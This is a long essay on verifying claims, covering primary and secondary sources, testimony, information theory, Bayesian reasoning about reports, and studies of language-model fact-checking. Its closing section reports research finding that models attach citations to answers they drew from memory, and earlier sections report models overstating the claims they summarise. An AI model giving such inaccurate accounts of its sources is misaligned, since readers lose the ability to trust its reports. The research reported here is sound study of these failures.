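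The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 58% of these reports. Opening the full paper only partly protects an agent, because the main text's conclusions contained spin in 50% of the reports and its results section in 29%. Spin can also mislead experts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later experiment in which Boutron's team randomly gave 300 clinicians an abstract with or without spin. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

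University press offices often exaggerate research before a journalist sees it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 on health-related studies, along with the journal papers and 668 news stories. Statements counted as exaggerated if they went further than the journal paper.

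| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists thus added some exaggeration, but much of what appeared in the news was already in the release. The table doesn't prove that the releases caused the news to exaggerate, because press officers and journalists may each be tempted to overstate the same findings.

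*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the wording of press releases carries over into news stories, using a randomised trial of 312 releases. The researchers suggested wording for some releases that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases, against 52% for the other releases, and the main claims in the stories hardly differed between the two groups. This was a weak test, since press offices rejected some of the suggestions and many of the other releases were already cautious. When the researchers instead grouped releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases if the release did and 32% if it did not, but this comparison was not randomised. Cautious wording did not reduce coverage in either comparison. Several news stories about one study may also be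 based on the same press release.

### Summaries by language models

Language models now produce many second-hand accounts, and they widen claims too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for overgeneralisations, such as changing "the drug helped these patients" to "the drug helps patients". Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

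Newer models have since replaced these, but the problem remains. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that all seven of the more recent systems it tested made some claims stronger than the cited pages warranted. An agent that reads another model's summary may therefore start from an overstated claim and overstate it further in its own report.

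### The misplaced decimal point

A correction can be as badly sourced as the error it corrects. Many people have heard that spinach is rich in iron, and many have also heard that this is a mistake, which arose when a nineteenth-century scientist misplaced a decimal point. The best-known version of the decimal-point story comes from Terence Hamblin, a cancer researcher, who wrote in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981 that German chemists had discovered the tenfold error in the 1930s.

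Rekdal used the case in *Academic Urban Legends* (2014). In passages reproduced in a forum post, *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, Rekdal points out that Hamblin gave no reference, name or date that anyone could use to check the story. Numerous authors still repeated it in articles and books.

*Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016) describes how the criminologist Mike Sutton tried to trace the error almost thirty years later. Sutton found no misplaced decimal point and concluded that Hamblin, who could not remember where he had read the story, might have made it up. He then discovered that the nutrition professor Arnold Bender had told the same story in the 1970s, so Hamblin had not invented it. Sutton blamed the high early figures on poor measurement, including iron from the heating dishes. But he had missed many of the German and French sources, and Mielewczik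 and Moll traced spinach's reputation for iron back to the 1850s, earlier than previous accounts had.

Bender had credited the discovery to a "Professor Schupan" in 1937. He explained the wrong figure's survival by remarking that "one does not always verify the findings of others". *The wrong old narrative*, a blog post on the affair, identifies Schupan as probably Werner Schuphan, who was still describing spinach as high in iron in 1940. The post also reports a real decimal error, in a 1939 article in *Science* about the iron in dried peas and beans. A journal printed the correction directly after a summary of research on oxalic acid in spinach and other vegetables. The blogger suggests that Bender, or the colleague who told him the story, merged the two in memory. That would explain a lot, but it is a guess about what someone misremembered decades ago.

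The story contains two claims that require different evidence. A laboratory can measure the iron in spinach today, but only the nineteenth-century tables can show whether someone misplaced a decimal point, and for decades people repeated the story without looking at them. An agent that finds a debunking should check it as carefully as the original claim, especially if the debunking makes a good anecdote.

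### Why people rely on testimony anyway

Anyone who refused to believe anything second-hand would know very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who observes that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and that most of us haven't made the observations which show that the stars are immensely far away. Even an agent that checks a press release against the journal paper is trusting the paper's authors about what happened in their laboratory.

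The same article gives a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is a special reason to object. If a stranger says that the petrol station is round the next corner, the driver just turns the corner. One argument for the rule is that people act on what they hear, so if most of it were false, their actions would keep failing and they would stop believing it. The argument isn't conclusive, because people might instead learn to accept reports only provisionally.

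Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing testimony. Reductionists hold that testimony deserves belief only because perception, memory and induction show it to be reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that it is a source of justification in its own right. On the reductionist view, an agent needs evidence of how reliable a kind of source is, such as the error rates for medical papers. On the anti-reductionist view, the agent can start from trust, but a causal headline about an observational study would still give it a special reason to object. The two views may therefore lead to much the same checks.

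The default rule applies most clearly to simple facts that the speaker can easily know, has little motive to lie about, and can expect disapproval for getting wrong. An anonymous page that earns money from advertising may meet none of these conditions. A chain of testimony also has to end with someone who found out the fact directly. Drotos and colleagues found no such person behind the lichen estimate, so repeating it could not make it knowledge.

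A good second-hand account can still serve a reader better than the original. A patient who reads one of the trial abstracts with spin will probably accept the authors' conclusion, whereas a statistician's commentary can explain that the main result may be due to chance. In the amyloid case, a fair review of all ten experimental papers would have been more informative than any one of them. News stories also help agents find originals. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Barnett, 2016) discusses evidence about evidence, and a news story about a trial is an example, because it indicates that the trial exists and roughly what it found. But an expert's account is worth less if the expert hasn't read the sources, and a reference list doesn't show which ones the expert read.

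## Primary sources and the case for always reading them

A reader who goes to the original avoids every error that enters in the retelling. Many teachers and editors therefore recommend always doing so, and the advice has an argument behind it:

1. A summary made only from a source carries no more information about the matter than the source does.
2. A verifier should use the most informative evidence.
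3. So a verifier should read the source.

Historians held a version of the first premise long before anyone proved it. The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos wrote in their 1898 handbook *Introduction to the Study of History* that a second-hand statement has no value "except in so far as it reproduces its source".

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, has a theorem that makes the premise exact. Suppose someone is buying a house and wants to know whether its foundations are sound. Let H be the true answer, P a surveyor's report and S a summary of that report. The mutual information I(H; P) is the average amount by which reading P reduces uncertainty about H. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the summary's author knew nothing about the house except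 what the report contained, the three form a chain, H → P → S, and

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; P)

This is the data-processing inequality. The proof adds up what P and S together reveal about H in two ways:

I(H; P) + I(H; S | P) = I(H; S) + I(H; P | S)

The summary adds no information about H for someone who already has the report, because the report was its author's only source, so I(H; S | P) is zero. I(H; P | S), the information the report adds for someone who already has the summary, can't be negative. I(H; P) is therefore at least as large as I(H; S).

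Suppose half of all such houses have sound foundations, and an engineer who reads the report reaches the right verdict 95% of the time. A verdict that is right with probability *p*, whether or not the foundations are sound, carries

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. The report therefore contains at least 0.71 bits. The engineer puts the verdict in a one-line summary but reverses it by mistake in one case in 18. The summary is then right 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits, and nobody can recover the difference from the summary alone.

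The theorem depends on two conditions that the argument leaves out. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, processing loses information "in the absence of additional information sources". *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) mentions the other condition, "a perfectly rational observer". In practice, summaries often draw on additional sources, and their readers are not perfectly rational.

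### Summaries with more than one source

Suppose three surveyors inspect the house independently and each is right 80% of the time. One report carries 0.28 bits. A summary that gives the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time and carries 0.52 bits, nearly twice as much as any single report. The inequality still holds if P stands for all three reports together, but "read the source" then means reading all three and weighing them at least as well as the summary's author did. Choosing between a synthesis and one of its studies is like choosing between this summary and one report, and in medicine there are further reasons not to rely on a single trial.

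The person writing a summary may also know something that is in none of the reports. A local engineer, for example, might add that the street stands on a filled-in pond. Langlois and Seignobos would strike this out, since they treat every addition by an intermediary as an alteration. Their rule works for a medieval chronicler who copied a lost text and had no other knowledge of the events, but here it would remove the most useful line in the summary.

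### Readers who can't use the original

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of the imperfect reader with encrypted text. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted version, so both versions carry the same mutual information about any question. Yet a human reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted one. Decryption adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it makes the information usable.

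They therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that a particular reader can use. If the reader gives the true answer a probability *q*, the reader's surprise is −log₂ *q* bits, which is small when *q* is close to 1. The usable information in a text is then

(lowest average surprise without the text) − (lowest average surprise with it)

where "lowest" means with the best method in V. If V includes every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing a text can increase the usable information in it.

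Suppose the house buyer has no training, and the surveyor's report is full of phrases such as "differential settlement". The buyer's own verdict from the report is right only 60% of the time.

| Reader | Text | Right verdicts | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Surveyor's report | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Buyer | Engineer's summary | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Buyer | Surveyor's report | 60% | 0.03 bits |

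The buyer learns far more from the engineer's summary than from the report, although the report contains more information. This is consistent with the inequality because the buyer's interpretation of the report is also a kind of summary, made by someone less skilled than the engineer. Neither summary can contain more information than the report, but the inequality doesn't establish which of the two contains more.

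The table assumes buyers know how unreliable their own reading is. If they don't, reading can leave them worse off than before. A buyer who is 95% sure of a verdict that is right 60% of the time has an average surprise of 1.77 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who read nothing and gave each verdict even odds. The measure Xu and colleagues propose can't capture this harm, because it assumes readers use the best method available to them and can ignore a text that doesn't help.

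Experts, too, can't work out everything that follows from what they read. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find it just by reading them. Similarly, an engineer who calculates how much load a beam can bear tells the buyer something that the beam's dimensions implied but that the buyer couldn't have worked out.

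"The most informative evidence" in the second premise therefore has to mean the most informative for the reader who will use it, and that isn't always the primary source. It is the primary source when the claim is about the source itself, such as what a minister said or what figure a table gives, because finding the answer there takes little skill. For other claims, the most informative evidence can differ between an agent and its user. An agent that understands surveyors' vocabulary should probably read the report even if the user would learn more from the summary.

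A verifier can also read both primary and secondary sources. The history teacher Eleanor Konik, in *Secondary sources are pretty great, actually*, suggests starting with an overview such as Wikipedia and then deciding whether to follow a claim to its primary sources. She warns that the plain text of a law can mislead because centuries of court decisions have shaped the meanings of legal words such as "negligence". Yet she reads proposed laws herself, because she finds political reporting unreliable. The bill shows whether a journalist quoted it correctly, and a lawyer's commentary explains what the wording would do. Reading both takes longer, which the second premise doesn't account for. Agents also sometimes retrieve the original record and then follow a summary of it instead.

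### How originals mislead

The inequality also sets no minimum for what a source contains. If a record is false, a perfect reader can extract everything in it and still be wrong. Source criticism is the historian's term for judging whether a document deserves belief, and Langlois and Seignobos begin theirs with the word "authentic", which means only that a document's origin is certain. Readers tend to assume that an authentic document's contents are true as well. Minutes of a meeting, for example, must include a date, a place and a list of people present, so a clerk may record what should have happened when something slightly different did. Someone who signed the minutes agreed to them but may not have been in the room. These falsehoods usually concern minor details, but an agent may be checking one of those details.

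Authors may also lie, usually for personal advantage, for the good of a group or out of vanity. The historian has to ask what the author thought was worth lying for, which may not be what the reader expects. For example, Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, and a reader who assumed that nobody would invent such a confession would have believed him.

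Honest authors can also be mistaken, like the witnesses in Schum's analysis, especially if they wrote long afterwards. Langlois and Seignobos treat memoirs written years later as second-hand. They say the same of much of a general's account of a battle, which mostly repeats what officers reported. They therefore recommend judging each statement in a document separately. They also warn against trusting an account because it is vivid or sounds sincere, since a practised liar can fake both.

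Historians start by doubting every statement until they have a reason to believe it. If only one witness reports something, the historian should write "Thucydides states" and not present the claim as fact. This reverses the default rule for testimony, which lets a driver believe a stranger about where to find a petrol station. The rules probably differ because the driver only needs somewhere to try, whereas the historian, like an AI agent that asserts a claim, is about to vouch for it to other people.

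A record can be accurate and still mislead someone who lacks the context. Konik describes giving eleven-year-olds a short passage from the Greek historian Herodotus about young people on Delos who cut off their hair and laid it on a grave. She thinks many of her pupils would have concluded that the Delians lived on a plain, although Delos is an island. This is only one teacher's impression, but an agent that reads a short extract from a long document runs the same risk.

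The wrong version of a source can also mislead an agent, such as a law without its later amendments. But the first draft of a witness statement is often more useful than the final one. Selective quotation can mislead even when the words are accurate. If a reviewer called a book's photographs brilliant and its text unreadable, a publisher can truthfully print "brilliant" on the cover. An agent can accidentally quote just as selectively if it searches a long page for a keyword and reads only the lines around it.

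### The amended police accounts at Hillsborough

A crowd crush at the Hillsborough football ground in Sheffield in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. South Yorkshire Police officers who had been on duty wrote accounts of what they saw, but not all of these first-hand statements by named witnesses reached investigators as written. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, found that the force and its lawyers had reviewed every account before submitting it and had amended 327 of them, almost a quarter. The IOPC's *New Hillsborough report* (2025) presents its findings as building on those of an independent panel, which in 2012 had identified 133 fewer amended accounts.

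In 63 accounts the reviewers removed or reworded criticism of senior officers or their command of the operation. They also deleted every reference to officers monitoring the spectator pens or closing the tunnel that led to them. Those references bore directly on whether the police were responsible for safety in the pens. Some officers objected and were pressured to accept the changes. The BBC's *Hillsborough papers* gives the example of Constable Brian Huckstepp, whose criticism of the police handling of the disaster was removed from his statement.

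Another force, West Midlands Police, was gathering evidence for the public inquiry. It interviewed no South Yorkshire officers and relied on the amended accounts, perhaps because the inquiry's timetable was tight. The IOPC's *How WMP responded to being told accounts were being amended* quotes a memo of 23 May in which a West Midlands officer said the changes were meant to remove emotional comments that "could be considered embarrassing or detrimental" to South Yorkshire Police. West Midlands Police told South Yorkshire's chief constable that officers were concerned, but did nothing to check or stop the process. It then kept using the accounts as primary evidence in its criminal investigation.

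Asking the historians' questions would have raised a suspicion here, since the force had an interest in how the accounts read. But the final text of an amended account doesn't show what was deleted, and every remaining sentence could be true. Criticism of senior officers also survived unchanged in 49 accounts, so a reader who sampled a few of those would have seen no sign of censorship. The IOPC concluded that the amendment process was not itself misconduct, because the force had no duty to volunteer damaging evidence as long as it didn't actively mislead.

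Investigators established the changes by comparing versions, and some officers told the inquiry in person about closing the tunnel. The case is therefore a poor argument for relying on summaries. Newspapers at the time were less reliable than the police accounts, and the IOPC found little or no evidence for the allegations about supporters in a notorious article in *The Sun*. An earlier original would have helped, together with some knowledge of how the later one came to be written. Anyone without access to the drafts can now learn more about the accounts from the IOPC's report than from reading the accounts, because its investigators saw both versions.

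### Why Wikipedia and fact-checkers have different rules

Two institutions that routinely check claims give nearly opposite instructions about using primary sources. Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, editors should base articles mainly on secondary sources, which analyse or interpret primary ones, and to a lesser extent on tertiary sources, such as encyclopedias and many textbooks. Editors may cite a primary source only for straightforward descriptive facts that any educated person could confirm by reading it, without specialised knowledge. Any interpretation must come from a published secondary source. The policy's categories differ slightly from the ones used here. Breaking news stories count as primary, for example, even if the reporter saw nothing first-hand.

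The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) accredits organisations that check public claims. The IFCN document *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to use the best available primary sources wherever suitable ones exist, and to explain any use of a secondary source. They must also check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant, and disclose interests that might affect a source's accuracy.

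The reasons behind the rules also differ. The IFCN wants readers to be able to repeat the check, which a link to the official table allows. Wikipedia says it is concerned that primary sources are easy to misuse and invite novel interpretations. Anyone can edit the site, and readers usually can't tell whether an editor is closer to the engineer or to the house buyer. Limiting editors to what an ordinary educated reader can confirm is sensible because it keeps them to claims for which a layperson can use the original nearly as well as an expert can.

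The two institutions also have different aims. An encyclopedia article reports what published work has concluded about a subject and gives each view its due weight, which can't be determined from original documents alone. A fact-checker decides whether a particular statement is accurate and publishes the verdict under the organisation's name. Suppose a minister claims that burglaries fell by a fifth, and the official table shows a fall of 12%. A fact-checker would cite the table and conclude that the minister exaggerated. A Wikipedia editor could cite the same table for the 12% figure, since the policy accepts that a primary source is generally the best source for its own contents. But the editor couldn't add that the minister exaggerated, because the policy forbids combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states.

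Wikipedia forbids editors from combining sourced facts to imply a conclusion that no source states. In its own example, an editor could write that the United Nations aims to maintain peace but there have been 160 wars since its creation, or that there have been only 160. Good sources could support both halves of either sentence, but the first implies that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded. Fact-checkers face the same temptation, and the IFCN code deals with it differently, by requiring their organisations to publish their methods and present the evidence on both sides.

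The rules can also work in sequence. Once the fact-checker has published its verdict on the minister, a Wikipedia editor can cite that article for the conclusion. An AI agent asked about the burglary claim is doing the fact-checker's job, but its user may know no more about its competence than a reader knows about an anonymous editor's. The agent can take the 12% from the table and present the comparison with the minister's figure as its own inference. To explain why burglaries fell, it should look for a criminologist's analysis.

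## Judging a claim from general principles

An agent that reads the burglary table also relies on general principles it never looked up, such as how percentages work and how much crime usually changes in a year. Such principles settle some claims outright. For example, arithmetic alone showed that the shopper with $10 had not bought six oranges at $2 each. Mathematics and well-tested physical laws can rule out a claim because they allow no exceptions, but they rarely show that a claim about a particular case is true, so only the receipt could show what the shopper did buy.

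Most general knowledge is weaker than arithmetic. Suppose a café with 30 seats claims to have served 900 lunches in two hours. Each seat would have had 30 customers, who ate for four minutes each. That is hard to believe, yet the claim could be true if most people bought sandwiches to take away. Base rates and typical behaviour only make a claim more or less likely, and so affect how much further evidence the agent should want. Even the sum about the oranges depends on prices that somebody had to look up. (Courts accept some common knowledge without proof, under a doctrine called judicial notice.)

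### Hume's argument about miracles

The best-known argument for judging reports from general principles comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1748 when anyone should believe a witness to a miracle. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. Long experience supports the law, but it also shows that witnesses lie and make mistakes. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should therefore consider which is less likely, that it happened or that the report is false, and "always reject the greater miracle".

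Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. Suppose an event happens in one case in 1,000, and a report of it is 99 times as likely if it happened as if it did not. The posterior odds are

(1 / 999) × 99 = 99 / 999

which is a probability of about 9%. The report is strong evidence and is still probably false. People who ignore the prior and answer "99%" commit the base-rate fallacy. The philosopher Peter Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, credits Hume with having identified it, and gives a harsher example. If a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, only about one positive result in 1,000 is correct.

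The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* derives a rule of thumb from the same equation. If the event would almost certainly have led to the report, the report raises the event's probability above 50% only if the event's prior probability is higher than the probability of a false report. Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant this.

The rule is easy to misapply. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper that prints the right winning number 99% of the time prints 718. Readers can reasonably believe it, because the newspaper is so rarely wrong. Someone misapplying the rule might combine that accuracy with the one-in-1,000 prior for ticket 718 and again get 9%.

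The mistake is in the likelihood ratio. If 718 lost, the newspaper prints 718 only if it makes an error (probability 0.01) and the error happens to produce that number out of 999 wrong ones. The ratio is therefore

0.99 / (0.01 / 999) = 98,901

and multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 999 gives 99 to 1, or 99%. A yes-or-no test can be wrong in only one way, whereas the newspaper's errors are spread over 999 numbers. Millican therefore replaces Hume's maxim with a narrower one: a report can make an unlikely event probable only if a false report of that particular event would be even less likely than the event.

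An agent should ask how likely a source would be to make this exact claim if it were false. A newspaper that misreports the winning lottery ticket has no reason to print 718 rather than any other wrong number. Someone who holds ticket 718 and wants to borrow money until the prize arrives does have a reason to say that 718 won, so the same claim from them is much weaker evidence.

More witnesses can also overcome a low prior, as the computing pioneer Charles Babbage pointed out in 1837. If each of several independent reports has a likelihood ratio of 99, the probability of the one-in-1,000 event is 9% after one report, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replied in 2015 that witnesses are probably never fully independent, even if they have not colluded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed also conceded that many partly dependent reports may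 still be enough, provided that the weight of each additional report doesn't shrink too quickly.

The prior is open to dispute. As Millican notes, a Christian agrees with Hume that the dead normally stay dead, but believes that God made an exception in one case. Counting ordinary deaths can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the same count.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

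In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. They had timed the particles, which pass through rock almost unhindered, between the CERN laboratory in Geneva and the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and measured them arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. A second run in November gave the same result. UPI (2012) reported that an error had long been suspected because the result contradicted Einstein's special relativity.

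The team put its combined uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so ordinary measurement error could hardly explain the gap. But that figure covered only the errors the team had thought of. Suppose that before the announcement, a physicist put the chance that neutrinos can travel this fast at one in a million, and the chance that an experiment this complicated has an unnoticed fault of the right size at one in 1,000. After the announcement, a fault would still be about 1,000 times as likely an explanation as neutrinos travelling that fast. The November run did little to change these relative odds because it used the same timing system, so the two results shared an evidence root.

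The fault was in an optical fibre that carried a timing signal to the experiment's equipment. News reports described a loose cable. The physicist Matt Strassler objects to that description, because the fibre carries light and simply had not been screwed in all the way. When the team tightened it, the timing shifted by about 75 nanoseconds. In a statement that appears in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012), CERN named a second possible fault, in an oscillator that supplied time stamps, and said that one fault would enlarge the measured effect and the other would reduce it. That may be why the shift from the fibre was larger than the 60 nanoseconds that needed explaining.

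Relativity gave physicists a good reason to expect a mistake, but they had to inspect the equipment to find out whether the fault was in the fibre, the oscillator or something else. An agent asked about the result in October 2011 could have said that OPERA had reported it, but that an error was the more likely explanation.

### The stones that fell from the sky

The same kind of reasoning misled eighteenth-century scholars. In 1768 people near Lucé, in France, heard a bang and saw a stone fall into a field. A committee of the French Academy of Sciences, which included the young chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed the stone and concluded that it had not fallen but was a rock containing pyrite that lightning had struck. In 1790 a mayor in Gascony and some 300 other people signed a statement about another fall, and the physicist Pierre Bertholon ridiculed them for certifying something he considered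 impossible.

In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni compared reports of fireballs and fallen stones from many countries and centuries, found that they resembled one another, and argued that the stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel in the iron of stones that had reportedly fallen in places far apart. The next year thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle, in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, collected matching accounts from separate villages, and noted that nobody had found such stones in the area before. Most scholars soon accepted that stones do fall from the sky.

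Hume's own argument can lead to this mistake. Millican discusses Hume's example of an Indian prince who had never experienced frost and refused to believe that water freezes. Hume thought the prince had reasoned "justly". If so, Hume's argument may also prevent people from accepting any surprising discovery that they can only learn about from others.

Scholars in 1790 doubted a report of stones falling from the sky, and physicists in 2011 doubted a report that conflicted with relativity. The physicists had much stronger grounds, because relativity had passed many precise tests that it would have failed if it were wrong. No law of physics forbids stones from falling, and the scholars doubted the report because they knew of no place above the clouds that stones could fall from. Nor had anyone searched the sky or the ground systematically, so the lack of well-attested cases was weak evidence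 that there were none. An agent that wants to reject a report on principle should first check which tests the principle has passed. It should also never set a prior at exactly zero, because no amount of evidence can raise it from there.

### When a high base rate is not enough

A reliable base rate can still be the wrong kind of evidence about an individual. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator at random for the price of a ticket. The probability that this person got in without paying is 50.1%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet it seems wrong to make the spectator pay, even if we change the numbers so that 990 people sneaked in and the probability is 99%.

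Now suppose instead that half the spectators paid, and an inspector testifies to seeing this one climb the fence. If the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 99, the probability that this spectator didn't pay is also 99%, but most people would be much more willing to hold the spectator liable. Something other than the probability must explain the difference.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that the difference between the two kinds of evidence is causal. In her view, the inspector's testimony is connected to what this spectator did, because the climb caused the inspector to see and later describe it, while the attendance figures have no such connection to the person in court. One objection is that the figures are causally connected too, because if the spectator climbed the fence, that act helped bring the number of non-payers to 990. A defender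 of Thomson's account has to explain why this is the wrong sort of causal link, which is not easy to do without assuming the answer.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different account in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had bought a ticket, the inspector would probably not have described a climb. The attendance figures would have seemed just as damning with 989 non-payers instead of 990. They connected sensitivity to incentives, because if courts relied on attendance figures, a spectator would gain almost no protection from a lawsuit by buying a ticket.

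But sensitivity seems too strict a requirement. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes, moments later, that it has reached the basement. They would have believed this even if the bag had caught on something, so their belief isn't sensitive, but most people would say that they know where the bag is. Beliefs based on how things usually go are nearly always insensitive in this way, so an agent that strictly required sensitivity couldn't assert even very safe ones.

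An agent can often avoid the dispute by stating what its evidence is about. It can say that 990 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, and that there is a 99% probability that a spectator chosen at random did not pay. The organisers need this base rate to estimate their losses. But if a user asks whether a named person sneaked in, the agent should say that it has no evidence about that person's conduct. How much evidence it needs before saying that a particular person sneaked in also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

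### Proofs that a computer has checked

If the premises of a deduction are true and each step is valid, the conclusion is true, so there is no gap between the general rule and the particular case. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. When it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a fault. A fault is unlikely to matter, since the part of the checker that has to be right is usually small and people can run a second checker. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim they want to make.

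The invariant subspace problem shows how much can depend on a few words. An operator is a rule for transforming the vectors of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, ordinary geometry extended to infinitely many dimensions) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An AI system might write a proof that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace, and a proof assistant might accept a formal version of the proof.

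The formal version might have left out "infinite-dimensional" and said "real" instead of "complex". A quarter turn of the plane would then be a counterexample, because it moves every line through the centre onto a different line. A checker would accept this proof, even though it would not settle the famous problem. If the statement had allowed the wider class of Banach spaces, the proof could have merely repeated a result from the 1980s. Someone who relies on a checked proof therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This takes far less time than checking the proof by hand, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

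The gap is wider when the claim is about the physical world. A checked proof that a beam will hold a given load is about equations, and a laboratory has to test whether the steel behaves as those equations assume.

### How well language models judge from memory

A language model that judges a claim without searching may be applying a principle or recalling a fact. Experiments seldom separate the two, but they do measure how well models judge claims overall. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) had models rate the truth of short claims from nine datasets. They scored each method by the percent chance that it rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50.

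OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 from memory, higher than the average for three small models with a search. The small models averaged 72.0 when asked for a rating in words, and 77.5 when they also received five search snippets. The best method without a search averaged 73.3 on the same models. It estimates whether a claim is true from the activity in the model's middle layers and ignores what the model writes. GPT-4.1 still ranked about one pair in six in the wrong order, and it is an older model, released in 2025.

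Judging a claim is harder when a model's memory conflicts with the page. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called PAVE, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked each model repeatedly for a verdict without evidence, and counted the verdict as confident if it was the same every time. If the verdict was right, they then supplied falsified evidence, and the persistence rate is the share of these cases in which the model kept its verdict. If the verdict was wrong, they supplied accurate evidence, and the correction rate is the share in which the model changed to the right one. The table gives both rates for confident verdicts.

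| Model | Persistence | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

A coin toss between the two possible verdicts would score 50% on each measure, for a total of 100%. Only DeepSeek-V3's total is clearly higher. Accuracy without evidence predicted these results poorly. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of claims from memory, the best of the seven models, but on only 44.7% after reading falsified evidence.

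These models date from 2023 to 2025, and several are small, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model did far better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The test is also hard, because the model had to infer from the text alone which evidence was false, while Sun and colleagues already knew.

Models can also keep a verdict after the evidence for it is removed. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. On a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, four models kept 25% to 56% of their original accuracy, although the right answer was usually that the evidence was no longer sufficient. Some of the original verdicts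 were still justified, because the remaining text sometimes contained other support.

Ordinary training on claims and evidence made the problem worse, and the trained model kept 89% of its accuracy without the evidence. When the training also included examples with the evidence removed, the figure fell to about 1%. A model trained this second way reports faithfully what a document supports. That suits some questions, but someone who asks whether a claim is true may be glad of an answer from memory, provided the agent labels it as one.

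### Citations for answers that came from memory

Agents do not always label such answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave models several passages and a question, then changed a value, such as a year, wherever it appeared in the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the old value was answering from memory. Six small open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested. In the four larger Qwen and Llama models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, although the passages now gave a different value.

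In ordinary use the passage usually agrees with the model's memory, so the citation looks fine. A reader who opens the page will find the right year and may conclude that the agent took it from there. Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim, and these did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory.

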